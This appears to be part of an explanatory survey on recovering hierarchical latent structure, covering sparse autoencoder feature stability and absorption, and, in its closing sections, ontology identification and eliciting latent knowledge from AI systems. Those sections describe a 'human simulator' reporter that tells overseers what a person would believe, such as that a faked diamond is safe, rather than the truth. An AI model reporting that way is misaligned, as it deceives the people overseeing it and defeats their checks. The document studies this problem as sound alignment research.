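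The same difficulty arises with text. Kirchner computed condensation scores for features of small language models, with word positions as the observations. The features improved the score on the openings of children's stories, where phrases such as "once upon a time" recur in the same positions. In random passages from the web, no method differed from storing each word separately by more than about 0.1 bits. Kirchner cautions that this shows only that shared concepts are not tied to positions in a random passage, not that ordinary text lacks them. Grammatical units such as noun phrases might work better as observations.

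Readers of Ruthenis's essay suggested several solutions. One is to add variables that control how other variables are related. The glider's position would then indicate which cells to inspect to find its shape, much as the result of one step in a program can determine which step to run next. Further variables could in turn control these relations. A related idea is to let the graph of dependencies vary with context. As the controlling variable changes, one graph would gradually fit the data worse and another better.

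These proposals can describe a moving glider, but the theorems on condensation assume fixed scopes, so they do not apply. Recording each cell's location relative to the glider would keep the scopes fixed. But then someone would have to find the glider before applying the theory, and two learners who chose different reference points would start from different observations.

Another reader suggested a way to find such objects without trying every possible description. If a grid contains only a glider, one can run it for 1,000 steps and select the cells that changed, which form the glider's trail, to examine more closely. The reader expects similar methods to work with many objects, but their trails would cross and one would have to separate them.

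Ruthenis proposes learning a probability distribution over structures. Seeing a dog, for example, makes it likely that the data also contain four legs and an owner nearby, and that the same dog will be present a moment later, perhaps in a slightly different place. A learner could use such expectations to choose which transformations of new data to try until a familiar pattern appears. Convolutional networks already do this for shifts in position, by applying the same feature detectors everywhere in an image. Ruthenis wants to extend the principle to any change of representation and has offered bounties for ways to formalise it.

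## Whether trained neural networks recover the hierarchy in their data

The theorems on trees, pure children and condensation describe what an ideal learner could recover. A neural network that learns to classify or predict need not satisfy their conditions, so researchers have looked inside trained networks. Some use artificial data with a known hierarchy. Others use networks trained on ordinary text, where the true hierarchy is unknown and the main available test is whether separate runs find the same concepts.

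### Strings from a known tree

*How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2023) introduced the random hierarchy model, an artificial language. Each string starts as a class label, which is replaced with a group of $s$ symbols. Each of these is replaced with $s$ lower-level symbols, and so on for $L$ levels, which gives a string of $d=s^L$ visible symbols. Each symbol has $m$ possible replacements. For example, A might become $xy$ or $zx$, and B might become $yx$ or $zz$. These rules are drawn at random once and then stay fixed.

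Groups that can replace the same symbol, such as $xy$ and $zx$, are synonyms. No group can replace two different symbols, so anyone who knows the rules can work back from a string to every hidden symbol above it. By contrast, an extinct ancestor's DNA base stays uncertain. The model also differs from a latent tree model because it samples sibling symbols jointly, so they can remain dependent given their parent.

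The rules can exclude almost all strings. In an example from *Why Gaussian Diffusion Models Fail on Discrete Data* (2026), there are 16 symbols at each level, with $s=2$, $m=4$ and $L=3$. Generating a string of eight symbols takes seven replacements with four options each, so one starting symbol can produce $4^7=16{,}384$ strings, out of about 4 billion possible strings of that length.

A learner can find synonyms by counting how often each group occurs in each class. At a given position, synonyms have the same class probabilities, whereas groups with different parents usually don't. If there are $v$ symbols per level, there are $mv$ valid groups. A class reaches a given position through $m^L$ sequences of choices, or $m^L/(mv)$ per group on average. Because the rules are random, this number varies between groups by a relative amount of about $(m^L/(mv))^{-1/2}$. In a sample of $P$ strings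 from $n_c$ classes, each combination of class and group occurs about $P/(n_cmv)$ times, which gives a relative sampling error of $(P/(n_cmv))^{-1/2}$. The real differences exceed this error once

$$P>n_c\,m^L.$$

Deep networks needed about this many examples. For $L=3$, $s=2$ and $n_c=m=v=8$, the formula gives 4,096 of the 16.8 million possible strings. A fourth level multiplies the number of examples by only 8, to 32,768, but raises the number of possible strings to $2.8\times10^{14}$. Networks with a single hidden layer needed a substantial fraction of all strings. Cagnetta and colleagues also built a version in which no group predicts the class, which generalises the parity puzzle from the section on sample sizes. Even deep networks did little better than guessing on this version after training on over 90% of the strings.

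To look inside the networks, the researchers replaced every group at level $l$ with a random synonym and measured the change in layer $k$. Let $f_k(x)$ be the layer's activity for string $x$, $x'$ the string after the replacement, and $y$ an unrelated string. The sensitivity is

$$S_{k,l}=\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|f_k(x)-f_k(x')\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|f_k(x)-f_k(y)\|^2}.$$

In convolutional networks, which process neighbouring symbols in groups, layers treated level-1 synonyms nearly alike from the second layer on, level-2 synonyms from the third, and so on. The layers therefore matched the levels of the tree. This pattern appeared for all levels at the same training set size.

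This result does not show that networks can recover a hierarchy from observations alone, because the training data included class labels. With $m=v=8$ and $s=2$, all strings of eight symbols are valid and equally likely. Without the labels, the strings therefore contain no information about the hierarchy.

### Transformers and diffusion models

Cagnetta, Favero and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages*, removed the labels and trained networks to predict the last symbol of a string from the others. The rules must now exclude some strings, since otherwise the symbols would be independent. Let $f=m/v^{s-1}$ be the share of all groups that the rules allow. The theory predicts that finding the hidden symbols up to level $\ell$ takes a number of examples on the scale of

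$$P_\ell^{\text{transformer}}=\frac{v\,m^{2\ell+1}}{1-f},\qquad P_\ell^{\text{convolutional}}=\frac{v\,m^{\ell+2}}{1-f}.$$

For $s=2$, $v=24$ and $m=6$, these scales are:

| Hidden symbols up to level | Transformer | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,900 | 6,900 |
| 2 | 249,000 | 41,500 |
| 3 | 9.0 million | 249,000 |

The difference comes from how the networks use correlations. A convolutional network applies the same weights at every position, so once it has learned to recognise a hidden symbol in one place, it can do so everywhere. It can then correlate the last visible symbol with hidden symbols, which are closer to it in the tree than other visible symbols are. Estimating ancestors similarly reduces the data needed to reconstruct evolutionary trees. A transformer has to learn the rules separately at each position, so it relies on weaker correlations over longer paths.

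The experimental results matched both predictions for several values of $m$ and $v$. The transformers' error fell in steps as they learned to use one level after another. Networks that processed neighbouring symbols in groups but had separate weights at each position kept up with the convolutional networks for two steps and then fell behind, which supports this explanation.

The researchers also tested whether the transformer's last layer represents the hidden symbols. They either replaced a hidden symbol, along with everything below it, or kept the symbol and changed only its replacement rule. After each step in training, the last layer responded strongly to the first kind of change and very little to the second, so it represented the hidden symbol rather than the particular symbols that replaced it. But a test of the last layer cannot show whether earlier layers match lower levels of the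 tree. Each layer of the study's convolutional networks combined exactly $s$ neighbours, as the tree does, so their design made it easy for layers to match levels.

Networks don't always learn a hierarchy when another explanation also fits the data. Cagnetta and colleagues cite experiments in which the training data fitted both a hierarchical grammar and a non-hierarchical model. Neither recurrent networks nor transformers consistently learned the grammar rather than the alternative.

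The hierarchy can also appear in the order in which a diffusion model forms an image. *Diffusion Models and Concept Formation* (2026) cites analyses that found an intermediate noise level at which the image's general class is settled but its fine details are not. This fits the tests of selection models, in which features from noisier steps covered larger parts of the image.

However, the order in which features appear is weak evidence about a network's internal structure. A perfect denoiser's outputs depend only on the data distribution, not on how it computes them. *Sampling Data with Chains of Forward-Backward Diffusion Steps* (2026) studies the random hierarchy model with such a denoiser, which computes exact probabilities without a trained network. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) trains diffusion models on these strings, but their convolutional filters have the same size and spacing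 as the groups in the tree. Part of the hierarchy is therefore built into the network, as with the convolutional classifiers.

### Sparse autoencoders and random seeds

For networks trained on real text, researchers usually look for concepts with a sparse autoencoder. When a language model reads a word, one of its layers produces a list of numbers, $h$, called its activity. The autoencoder approximates it as

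$$\hat h=b+\sum_{i=1}^{F}z_i\,e_i,$$

where $b$ is a constant, each $e_i$ is a learned direction and each $z_i\ge0$ is the strength of feature $i$. Together, the features form a dictionary, which is usually much larger than the number of entries in $h$. For any one word, almost all $z_i$ are zero. A TopK autoencoder enforces this by keeping only the $k$ largest. An older type, called ReLU, instead adds a penalty on the total strength of the features. Researchers then interpret a feature by looking at the words that activate it.

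Training an autoencoder starts from random values set by a number called a seed. If the features are the network's real concepts, training with a different seed should produce the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* by pairing the features of two autoencoders one to one. They counted a pair as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7, where 1 means identical directions, for both the vectors $e_i$ and the weights that compute $z_i$.

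In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) trained three autoencoders for each of several values of $k$. Both groups compared only the vectors $e_i$ and used the same threshold.

| Study | Network | Features in dictionary | Features that recur |
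|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | about 131,000 | 30% in one other run |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M | 32,768 | 42% in one other run |
| Gerasimov and colleagues, $k=64$ | GPT-2 | 16,384 | 52% in at least 95% of other runs |
| Lim and colleagues, $k=64$ | Pythia 70M | 8,192 | 64% in both other runs |
| Lim and colleagues, $k=256$ | Pythia 70M | 8,192 | 3% in both other runs |

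The rows are not directly comparable, because the networks, dictionary sizes and matching rules all differ. At $k=256$, only 21% of the features were active often enough to analyse, and about 16% of these recurred. Across the studies, longer training makes features more stable and a larger $k$ makes them less stable. More training does not remove the problem, though, since the share of features that almost never recur levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion words and word fragments in Gerasimov and colleagues' experiments.

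Features with no close counterpart in a second run can still look meaningful. One of Paulo and Belrose's examples responds to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. But Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features matter less on average. Switching them off harmed the autoencoder's reconstructions and the language model's predictions much less than switching off a quarter as many stable ones. Unstable features also responded more often to spelling and punctuation, while stable ones responded more often to phrases and broader meanings.

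Unstable features point in different directions in different runs, but together they span nearly the same subspace each time. This resembles the ambiguity between the pair $V$ and $N$ and the rotated pair $G$ and $D$ in the six-test example.

Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this effect with artificial data built from 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty had generic directions, and 20 lay in a single plane. Autoencoders with different seeds almost always recovered the first 80, but a typical feature from the plane recurred in only about a quarter of runs. Such ambiguity is therefore enough to produce unstable features, although it may not explain all of them in real networks.

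Other designs are more stable but usually less accurate. In the GPT-2 experiments, 81% of a ReLU autoencoder's features were stable, compared with 52% for a TopK autoencoder at about the same sparsity. But the ReLU autoencoder explained only 83% of the variance in the activity, compared with 89% for TopK. Gerasimov and colleagues avoided this trade-off by combining features that recurred across several runs and then briefly training the combined dictionary.

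Lim and colleagues used six statistics from a single run to predict which features would recur in other runs, with a score of 0.87 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best single predictor was how close a feature's direction is to those of its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Features in crowded regions were more stable, although Lim and colleagues had expected them to be less stable because there are more alternative directions nearby.

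### Larger dictionaries and feature splitting

The concepts an autoencoder finds also depend on the size of its dictionary. A small dictionary might have one feature for punctuation, while a larger one has separate features for commas, full stops and question marks. Researchers call this feature splitting. It resembles moving down a hierarchy, but the larger dictionary may no longer have a feature for the general concept.

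Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, compared dictionaries with 768 to 98,304 features on the same layer of GPT-2. They added features from a larger dictionary to a smaller one and checked whether the reconstruction improved. Features without a close counterpart in the smaller dictionary usually improved it, which shows that the smaller dictionary had missed something. For example, the 1,536-feature dictionary had a feature for the phrase "make sure", but the 768-feature one had nothing similar. Features with a close counterpart usually made the reconstruction worse, because the combined dictionary then represented the same information twice.

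Larger dictionaries also merge concepts. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary of six features can describe a blue square with two active features, "blue" and "square". A dictionary of nine can have one feature for each combination, so a blue square needs only one active feature. Training favours the second solution because it is sparser, although colour and shape are the more basic concepts.

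Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second autoencoder on the directions of 49,152 features from the first. It described the feature for Albert Einstein as a combination of science, famous people, Germany and a few other parts, including words that start with a capital E. A language model that read only the descriptions of a feature's parts picked the right feature from five options 73% of the time. But the parts explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so they are not a complete list of basic concepts either. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size gives a unique and complete set of basic features.

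### Feature absorption

Sparsity causes a more serious problem, called feature absorption, when one concept implies another. Suppose a network represents "starts with E" by a direction $p$ and adds a direction $c$ for the word "elephant", so its activity for "elephant" is $p+c$. An autoencoder with the features $p$ and $c$ needs both to reconstruct this activity. If it instead learns the features $p$ and $p+c$, it can reconstruct the activity just as exactly with only $p+c$ active. The feature $p$ then means "starts with E, except elephant".

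*A is for Absorption* (2024) demonstrates the effect with four artificial features. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. When one occurred only with another, it absorbed part of the more general feature. Descriptions with and without absorption both fitted the data perfectly, but the autoencoder learned the wrong one because it was sparser. For the six tests, preferring fewer arrows led to $V$ and $N$. Counting active features instead of arrows can therefore favour a different hierarchy.

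Zhang (2026), in *HiPACE*, studied a different kind of absorption, in which a parent concept and its children collapse into one shared direction. Suppose $k$ children of the same parent are active, and each adds its own detail of size $\alpha$ in a separate direction. If each active feature costs $\lambda$, describing the children separately costs $k\lambda$ and leaves no error. Describing only what they share costs $\lambda$ plus an error of $k\alpha^2$. The shared description is therefore cheaper when

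$$\lambda>\frac{k}{k-1}\,\alpha^2.$$

Zhang tested the predictions on autoencoders for Pythia 160M, using families of words such as fruit, apple, banana and pear. The gap between parent and child directions followed the predicted order, with partial correlations of −0.61 and −0.91 in two layers for families not used to choose the measure. Correlations for shuffled families were weaker.

### Autoencoders with levels

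*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) changes the training objective to prevent absorption, in which a general feature such as "starts with E" stays inactive for "elephant" because a specific elephant feature covers that word. In one experiment, the first 2,048 features had to reconstruct the network's activity on their own, then the first 6,144, and so on up to 65,536. If the general feature is among the first 2,048 and the elephant feature is not, leaving the general one inactive for "elephant" makes the first reconstruction worse, so training favors keeping the early features general.

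This design recovered a known tree of artificial features, while an ordinary autoencoder absorbed the parent features. On the language model Gemma 2 2B, with an average of 40 active features, the absorption rate for first letters fell from 0.49 to 0.05, but the variance explained also fell slightly, from 72% to 70%.

Such training does not ensure that another run finds the same features (*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, 2025). It also does not specify which general feature is the parent of which specific one. Researchers usually infer this afterwards by looking for features that are active only when another is. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) shows that this test can link unrelated concepts. In one case, a feature for times and dates was weakly active whenever a feature for words such as "Republican" and "Democrat" was active, so the test classed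 the political feature as a child of the time feature.

Cao and colleagues add the condition that the parent's and child's directions must both point towards the child's concept. Their Tree SAE gives each feature at most one parent and lets it become active only if its parent is. During training, inactive features can move to parents that need more children. In tests on GPT-2 with about 24,000 features, the Tree SAE found substantially more valid parent-child pairs than the other designs and avoided absorption about as well as Matryoshka autoencoders. Another hierarchical design, based on matching pursuit, reconstructed the activity best but had more absorption than an ordinary TopK autoencoder.

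Tree SAE also leaves many features unused, and some of its pairs still fail the new condition. Allowing each feature only one parent would produce a tree even if the network's concepts had several parents, just as fitting a tree to hybrid species leaves out part of their ancestry. Even if every pair is meaningful, another run could learn a different tree.

Providing labels for the most general concepts avoids part of this problem. Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Digging Deeper*, trained an image classifier with such labels and used a two-level autoencoder to search for more specific concepts. On artificial kitchen scenes, the method found ingredients such as apples and variants such as red apples, although the training labels included neither. The average scores for predicting these concepts were 0.80 and 0.79, on the same scale from 0.5 to 1. However, the averages include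 only discovered concepts that matched one on a prepared list with a score above 0.7, so they do not measure how many of the discovered concepts were spurious.

### Similarity between networks

If different networks learned the same hierarchy, their internal activity should be similar in some way. Lim and colleagues summarise two papers on this question. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, that networks converge towards a shared statistical model of reality. In 2026, Gröger and colleagues found that calibrating global measures of similarity removes most of the apparent convergence. Networks remain similar in their local neighbourhoods, meaning which inputs are close to each other.

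Neither result establishes a shared hierarchy. Suppose two networks process pictures of black cats, white cats, black dogs and white dogs. One groups the four categories by species and the other by colour. In each network, pictures in the same category are at distance 1, pictures in different categories of the same group are at distance 8, and pictures in different groups are at distance 10. If the categories are large and of equal size, the distances in the two networks have a correlation of 0.93, and every picture's nearest neighbours belong to its own category in both, even though the level above the categories is completely different.

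The quartet test would detect the disagreement. In the first network, the distances between categories add up to 16 when the categories are paired by species and to 20 for each of the other two pairings. In the second, pairing by colour gives the smallest sum. The distances can thus contain information about a hierarchy that is lost in a single similarity score. They cannot determine individual features, because replacing $V$ and $N$ with the rotated pair $G$ and $D$ changes no distance. Agreement on local neighbourhoods is evidence for shared low-level categories, but networks could arrange them differently.

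### Instability of the tool or of the network

The experiments with different seeds all keep the language model fixed, so the differences in their results come from the autoencoders. Sharing 30% of features across seeds for Llama 3 8B does not mean that 70% of the model's concepts would change if it were retrained.

To check whether stable features reflect anything the network has learned, Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights. Few features recurred, compared with a large share for the trained network. Automatic explanations of the random network's features could still score highly, so a plausible explanation does not establish that a feature is real.

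Getting the same result from different seeds does not show that the result is correct either. In the elephant example, the wrong description scores better on the training objective, so more effective training would produce it more reliably. Such a method can give the same wrong answer every time, as parsimony can on a tree with long branches. Experiments with known features can detect this kind of error.

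Testing whether the networks themselves differ requires training several of them. Each network has its own coordinates, so their directions can't be compared directly, but one can compare which inputs activate each feature. Lim and colleagues made this comparison between autoencoders on the same network and found a median correlation of 0.90 between matched features. If features matched less closely between networks than between autoencoders on one network, the extra disagreement would be evidence that the networks differ.

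Lim and colleagues' predictor of stability also works on networks it wasn't trained on. After training on Pythia 70M, it scored 0.85 on Pythia 160M and 0.77 on GPT-2. This shows only that similar properties make features stable in each network; the features themselves may differ. Training several networks on strings from the random hierarchy model would allow a more direct test. Researchers could change the hidden symbols and measure each network's response to find which symbols it has learned, without using an autoencoder, and then check which of those symbols the autoencoders recover.

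## From a recoverable hierarchy to the concepts of an AI system

Suppose an AI system guards a diamond in a vault, and its world model contains only atoms. The model has a variable for the kind of atom at each point in space, but none for "diamond" or "vault". The owner wants the AI to choose plans that leave the diamond in the vault. To check a plan, the owner has to know which patterns in the model's variables correspond to that outcome. Finding these patterns is an example of ontology identification, where an ontology is the set of things a model uses to describe the world.

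The variables of a trained network have no labels. If they did, a program could easily check whether a diamond is inside the vault. *Ontology identification problem*, an article from Arbital, a former site for technical explanations, defines diamond as carbon atoms that each bond to four other carbon atoms, so the program could look for such a cluster and check its location. The article adds that we may not even know what diamonds ultimately consist of, since physicists could still discover something beneath quarks.

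The problem goes back to *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011). An ontological crisis occurs when an agent adopts a better world model in which its old goal no longer has a clear meaning. In de Blanc's example, an agent wants to stand at the right end of a corridor with four positions, and then learns that there are five. A program searched for the map between the two models under which each best reproduced the other's predictions. The map matched the ends of one corridor to the ends of the other, so the goal carried over. Arbital describes a worse case, in which an agent whose goal is to make diamonds can only represent universes of indivisible atoms. When experiments reveal quantum physics, the agent's simplest explanation is that a giant computer, built from indivisible atoms, is simulating it. The agent then tries to make diamonds outside the simulation.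 *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) applies the problem to trained networks, where the question is how to make a network report facts that affect its predictions but that no camera shows.

The theorems on latent structure suggest a hopeful argument:

1. We and the AI predict the same observations.
2. The structure behind these observations belongs to an identifiable class, so the predictions determine its latent variables.
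3. The AI's internal model represents this structure and does not merely produce the right predictions.
4. The concept we care about is one of the latent variables, or nodes, of this structure.

If all of this is true, the AI's model contains a counterpart of our concept, and we can hope to locate it.

### Finer observations and better predictions

An AI may have sensors that people lack. We might observe two parts of a scene as $X_1$ and $X_2$, while the AI observes the same parts in more detail as $X_1'$ and $X_2'$. If $X_1'$ and $X_2'$ are independent given a latent variable, so are $X_1$ and $X_2$, because each is a function of its more detailed version. The AI's mediator is therefore also a mediator for our observations, and by the translation theorem it determines any natural latent we have. Evolutionary trees behave similarly, since adding species can add branches but does not change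 how the original species are related. We only need to compute our concepts from the AI's, though we may be unable to do the reverse.

The AI's better predictions are a more serious difficulty. The AI is useful because it can predict the results of plans that its owner cannot, so the two assign different probabilities even to what an ordinary camera will show. The example of the million-bit message showed that even a small disagreement can completely change which latent variables are natural. One could compare the two models only in situations that people understand well, where the models' predictions nearly agree. But this assumes that a variable matched in those situations keeps its meaning in the other situations, where the owner most needs answers.

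### Whether the world has one structure to recover

Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is the best-known argument that different learners will find the same structure. In the AXRP podcast interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), he divides it into three claims: many kinds of minds in our physical world will converge on roughly the same abstractions, these are mostly the abstractions that people use, and they mostly consist of information that remains relevant far from its source.

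Wentworth's telephone theorem supports the claim about distance. In a chain of variables where each depends only on the one before, information about the start can only decrease from one variable to the next. It can't fall below zero, so it must level off, and whatever remains then passes on almost without loss. For example, if a yes-or-no message has a 1% chance of flipping at each step, the original 1 bit shrinks to 0.013 bits after 100 steps and eventually to nothing. In a gas, collisions similarly erase information about single molecules but conserve the total energy.

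Ruthenis's *Research Agenda* (2025) makes the stronger claim that the world has an objectively privileged hierarchical structure, which compression can recover. The shortest complete description of a large and varied data set would store each shared fact once, at the appropriate level. If this description used unfamiliar concepts, it would have to define them. Ruthenis proposes measuring length in a language people can read, such as Python, and expects the shortest definitions to form a chain of simple steps from familiar concepts to new ones. The evidence is that people can already explain complicated things such as an economy or a body in terms of simpler parts. However, no algorithm can find the shortest description in general, and the simplest model can have the wrong structure, as with the misleading mixtures on evolutionary trees.

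In 2023, three researchers wrote out two of Wentworth's proofs in full and concluded that the theorems gave little direct support to the main claims of the hypothesis. One of their objections is that the results depend on which variables one uses, and not only on how one divides them, as in the three-coin example. Suppose two particles are either both near a point on the left or both near a point on the right, with independent Gaussian deviations of equal size. Either particle's position then reveals the side. But one can also describe the pair by its centre of mass and the displacement between the particles. These two quantities are independent, so the side is no longer redundant. Wentworth replied that physical locality favours one choice of variables, but one of the researchers answered that a centre of mass is also a very reasonable way to describe particles.

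They also objected that the theorems describe infinite limits, and that the limit of infinite distance leaves out everyday abstractions. For example, a gear's speed of rotation matters to someone standing next to it but not to anyone in another galaxy. Another reviewer, who shared Wentworth's aim, complained that a theorem about infinitely many variables does not apply to windows, of which there are only finitely many. The later theorem on natural latents largely resolves this objection because it covers finite observations, although Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that some observations have no natural latent, even approximately.

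The reviewer also criticised a theorem stating that data have a simple mathematical form if a short summary contains everything in them that is relevant to the underlying parameters. The theorem assumes that such summaries exist, but the reviewer thinks the real question is why the world so often allows them. The reviewer guesses that any definition loose enough to include windows will include a great many other abstractions. Which ones a mind uses would then depend on its design, training and goals.

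A more general objection is that physics has no single hierarchy of scales. Its theories apply in different regimes, often with abrupt transitions between them. Ray optics, for example, is the limit of wave optics for short wavelengths. Where light focuses into bright lines, ray optics predicts infinite brightness, and explaining the actual pattern of fringes requires concepts from both theories. Even the entropy of a gas depends on how finely one divides its possible states, which the microscopic laws do not determine. On this view, current AI systems resemble each other because people produced their training data. A network trained only on protein folding might form concepts with no human counterpart.

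This is a good reason to doubt that all learners must find the same hierarchy from atoms up to societies, but the owner of the diamond needs much less than that. People and AI systems trained on human data have similar observations of objects like diamonds and vaults, and even under the objection, such systems converge. But the agreement would then depend on the training data, and could weaken if developers trained later systems on different data.

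### Whether the AI's model contains the structure

An AI can predict perfectly without representing the structure in a usable form. Wentworth's example in the AXRP interview is a strategy that encrypts everything on the way in and decrypts it on the way out, with only noise in between. The 2023 critics identify a related gap in the theorems. Some one-to-one functions are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Their output still contains all the information in the input, so the two are equivalent in a theorem about information.

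Wentworth expects training to avoid such solutions because it favours strategies that keep working when the data or the network's parameters change slightly. No theorem guarantees this, but the experiments with artificial languages are encouraging because networks came to represent hidden symbols even though their training rewarded only correct predictions.

A more ordinary problem is that a network may use its limited capacity for shortcuts. Suppose a theft occurs in one of every 10,000 hours. Knowing whether a theft occurred in a given hour can improve predictions of the camera image by at most 0.0015 bits on average, while flickering lamps and moving shadows may account for thousands of bits. A network can therefore predict well by assuming that the next image will resemble the last, and it gains more from modelling the lamps than the thefts.

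This is less likely if the network has to predict the results of many complicated plans, including some that involve theft. Christiano and colleagues argue that if a network correctly predicts that the camera will show a diamond because a robber has tampered with the camera, the tampering must affect the network's internal variables somehow, though it need not correspond to any single one. They consider a tidy model of the world in terms of atoms unlikely, and worry more about networks whose internal workings don't resemble abstractions at all.

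### Concepts that are not nodes

A model that represents the world as atoms has no node for the diamond. Christiano and colleagues therefore require only that each human concept be a function of the AI's variables. For the diamond, this function would search all positions in the model and return whether the diamond is inside the vault, in a robber's bag or out of the country. An identifiability theorem could identify the variables that the function needs, but it would not provide the function.

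For a concept such as wellbeing, it may be unclear which function to use. Suppose a recovered hierarchy has nodes for a person's health, mood and friendships, and we define wellbeing as a weighted sum of the three. Changing the weights changes which lives count as better, but it does not change any prediction, so we cannot learn the right weights from the data. Similarly, if verbal and numerical ability are the real causes in the six-test example, we can calculate general ability from them only after deciding how much each should count.

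Even simple concepts can require such decisions in unusual cases. One example from Arbital is whether an AI with the goal of making diamonds should count those made of carbon-14, which forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons. A better world model would include the neutrons but wouldn't determine whether they matter. Similarly, we could know everything about the mental abilities of chimpanzees and still disagree about how much to care about chimpanzees.

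Wentworth replies to a similar example, whether a whale is a fish, by treating concepts as clusters of similar things. Whales share many properties with fish and many with mammals, and the more useful grouping depends on whether one studies body shape or genes. The clusters can be objective even if their boundaries are not. This helps with diamonds, almost all of which are typical cases, but less with wellbeing, because people disagree about its main components as well as about unusual cases.

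Christiano and colleagues avoid this difficulty by considering only straightforward questions about the world, such as whether the diamond is in the room. They argue that answers to such questions may be enough to define an acceptable goal even for a very powerful AI. The short essay *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* also treats perceptible objects as the easiest case. It predicts that advanced systems will keep using features similar to ours to recognise dogs or tables, but will develop unfamiliar concepts in physics and mathematics.

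### Naming the nodes

Even if the whole argument succeeds, the theorems identify nodes only up to relabelling, so we would still need to find out which of the unnamed variables means "the diamond is in the vault". Choosing names by interpretation is risky. *Cognitive Constructivism and the Epistemic Significance of Sharp Statistical Hypotheses* (2010) quotes the statistician Brian Everitt's complaint that researchers name factors and then treat them as real things. According to Everitt, "verbal ability" may be only shorthand for the correlations among certain tests.

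Labelled examples are more reliable, and a few may be enough. Suppose the AI's model has a million yes-or-no nodes that vary independently, each equally likely to be in either state. One of them represents whether the diamond is in the vault. Either state of a node could mean "yes", so there are two million possible readings. Each labelled situation eliminates about half of the remaining wrong ones. After 31 random situations, the chance that any wrong reading still fits is about 0.1%.

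Wentworth uses a similar argument to explain how babies learn the word "apple" from one or two examples. There are $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ possible images of a million bits. A learner that considered every way of sorting them into apples and non-apples equally plausible would have to see almost all of them to learn the word. Babies must therefore start with strong expectations about which categories words refer to, and natural abstractions could provide these expectations.

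Shared sensors and actions can also help with naming. In de Blanc's corridor, the agent can see which end it has reached, and both models use the same actions for moving left and right. If the agent could see only that it was at an end, and the actions had no labels, the mirror image of the corridor would fit equally well. Translating the goal from one model to the other could then place it at the wrong end.

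The estimate of 31 examples depends on the nodes being independent. If two nodes differ in only one of 10,000 situations, it takes 10,000 random examples on average to find one that distinguishes them. *implications of automated ontology identification* argues more generally that two possible settings can agree on all labelled cases and differ on a new one. A method that must never wrongly answer "yes" therefore has to answer "no" on the new case, even if the correct answer is "yes".

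The philosopher W. V. Quine argued in 1960 that some ambiguities remain however much evidence we collect. A linguist who hears "gavagai" whenever a rabbit appears could translate it as "rabbit" or as "undetached rabbit parts". The linguist can make either choice fit everything the speakers say by adjusting the translations of other words.

This kind of indeterminacy is harmless for the vault. A diamond is in the vault exactly when undetached diamond parts are, so the owner always gets the same answer under either reading. Ambiguity is dangerous when two readings agree on the labelled examples but can differ elsewhere, such as "the diamond is in the vault" and "the camera shows the diamond in the vault".

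### Reporting facts or imitating people

Christiano and colleagues study this danger in a network that predicts what a camera will show after each possible plan. They add a part called the reporter, which uses the network's internal activity to answer questions. People train the reporter on situations they understand, hoping it will also answer correctly in situations they don't.

This training could produce either of two reporters. A direct translator finds the variables that represent the diamond and reports where it is. A human simulator works out what a person watching the predicted video would believe and reports that. Both give the same answers on the training examples. But if a plan replaces the diamond with a convincing fake, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is safe. Mistakes in the training labels would favour the human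 simulator, because it reproduces them.

Penalising complexity favours the direct translator only if it is simpler than the human simulator, and in a large enough network it may not be. The human simulator has to include a whole model of human reasoning, but that model stays the same size as the AI's world model grows, while translation can become more complicated. Penalising computing time has a similar weakness, although Christiano and colleagues leave open whether sufficiently hard training questions could overcome it.

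They also consider penalising reporters that rely on late stages of the network's computation, such as the finished video. Suppose a robber rigs the camera and then steals the diamond only if nobody will notice. Once the camera is rigged, the network can predict that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet whether the robber will take it. A reporter penalised for using later stages may therefore learn to report what people will believe instead of whether the diamond is actually safe.

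An identifiability theorem could make a complexity penalty more effective. If the diamond's presence in the vault is one of a million recovered nodes, specifying the node and which of its states means "yes" takes about 21 bits, far fewer than a model of human reasoning would need. However, an AI that predicts people well may also have a node for what the owner will believe, and specifying that node also takes about 21 bits.

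Distinguishing the two nodes requires correct labels for situations in which people watching the video would be wrong. Christiano and colleagues suggest tampering with the vault and labeling the results truthfully. A single successful deception would rule out the node for the owner's belief. But it would not rule out a node for what a well-informed person would conclude after considering every trick that people know. The two remaining nodes would differ only when the AI used a trick that no human understands, and then nobody could provide the correct label.
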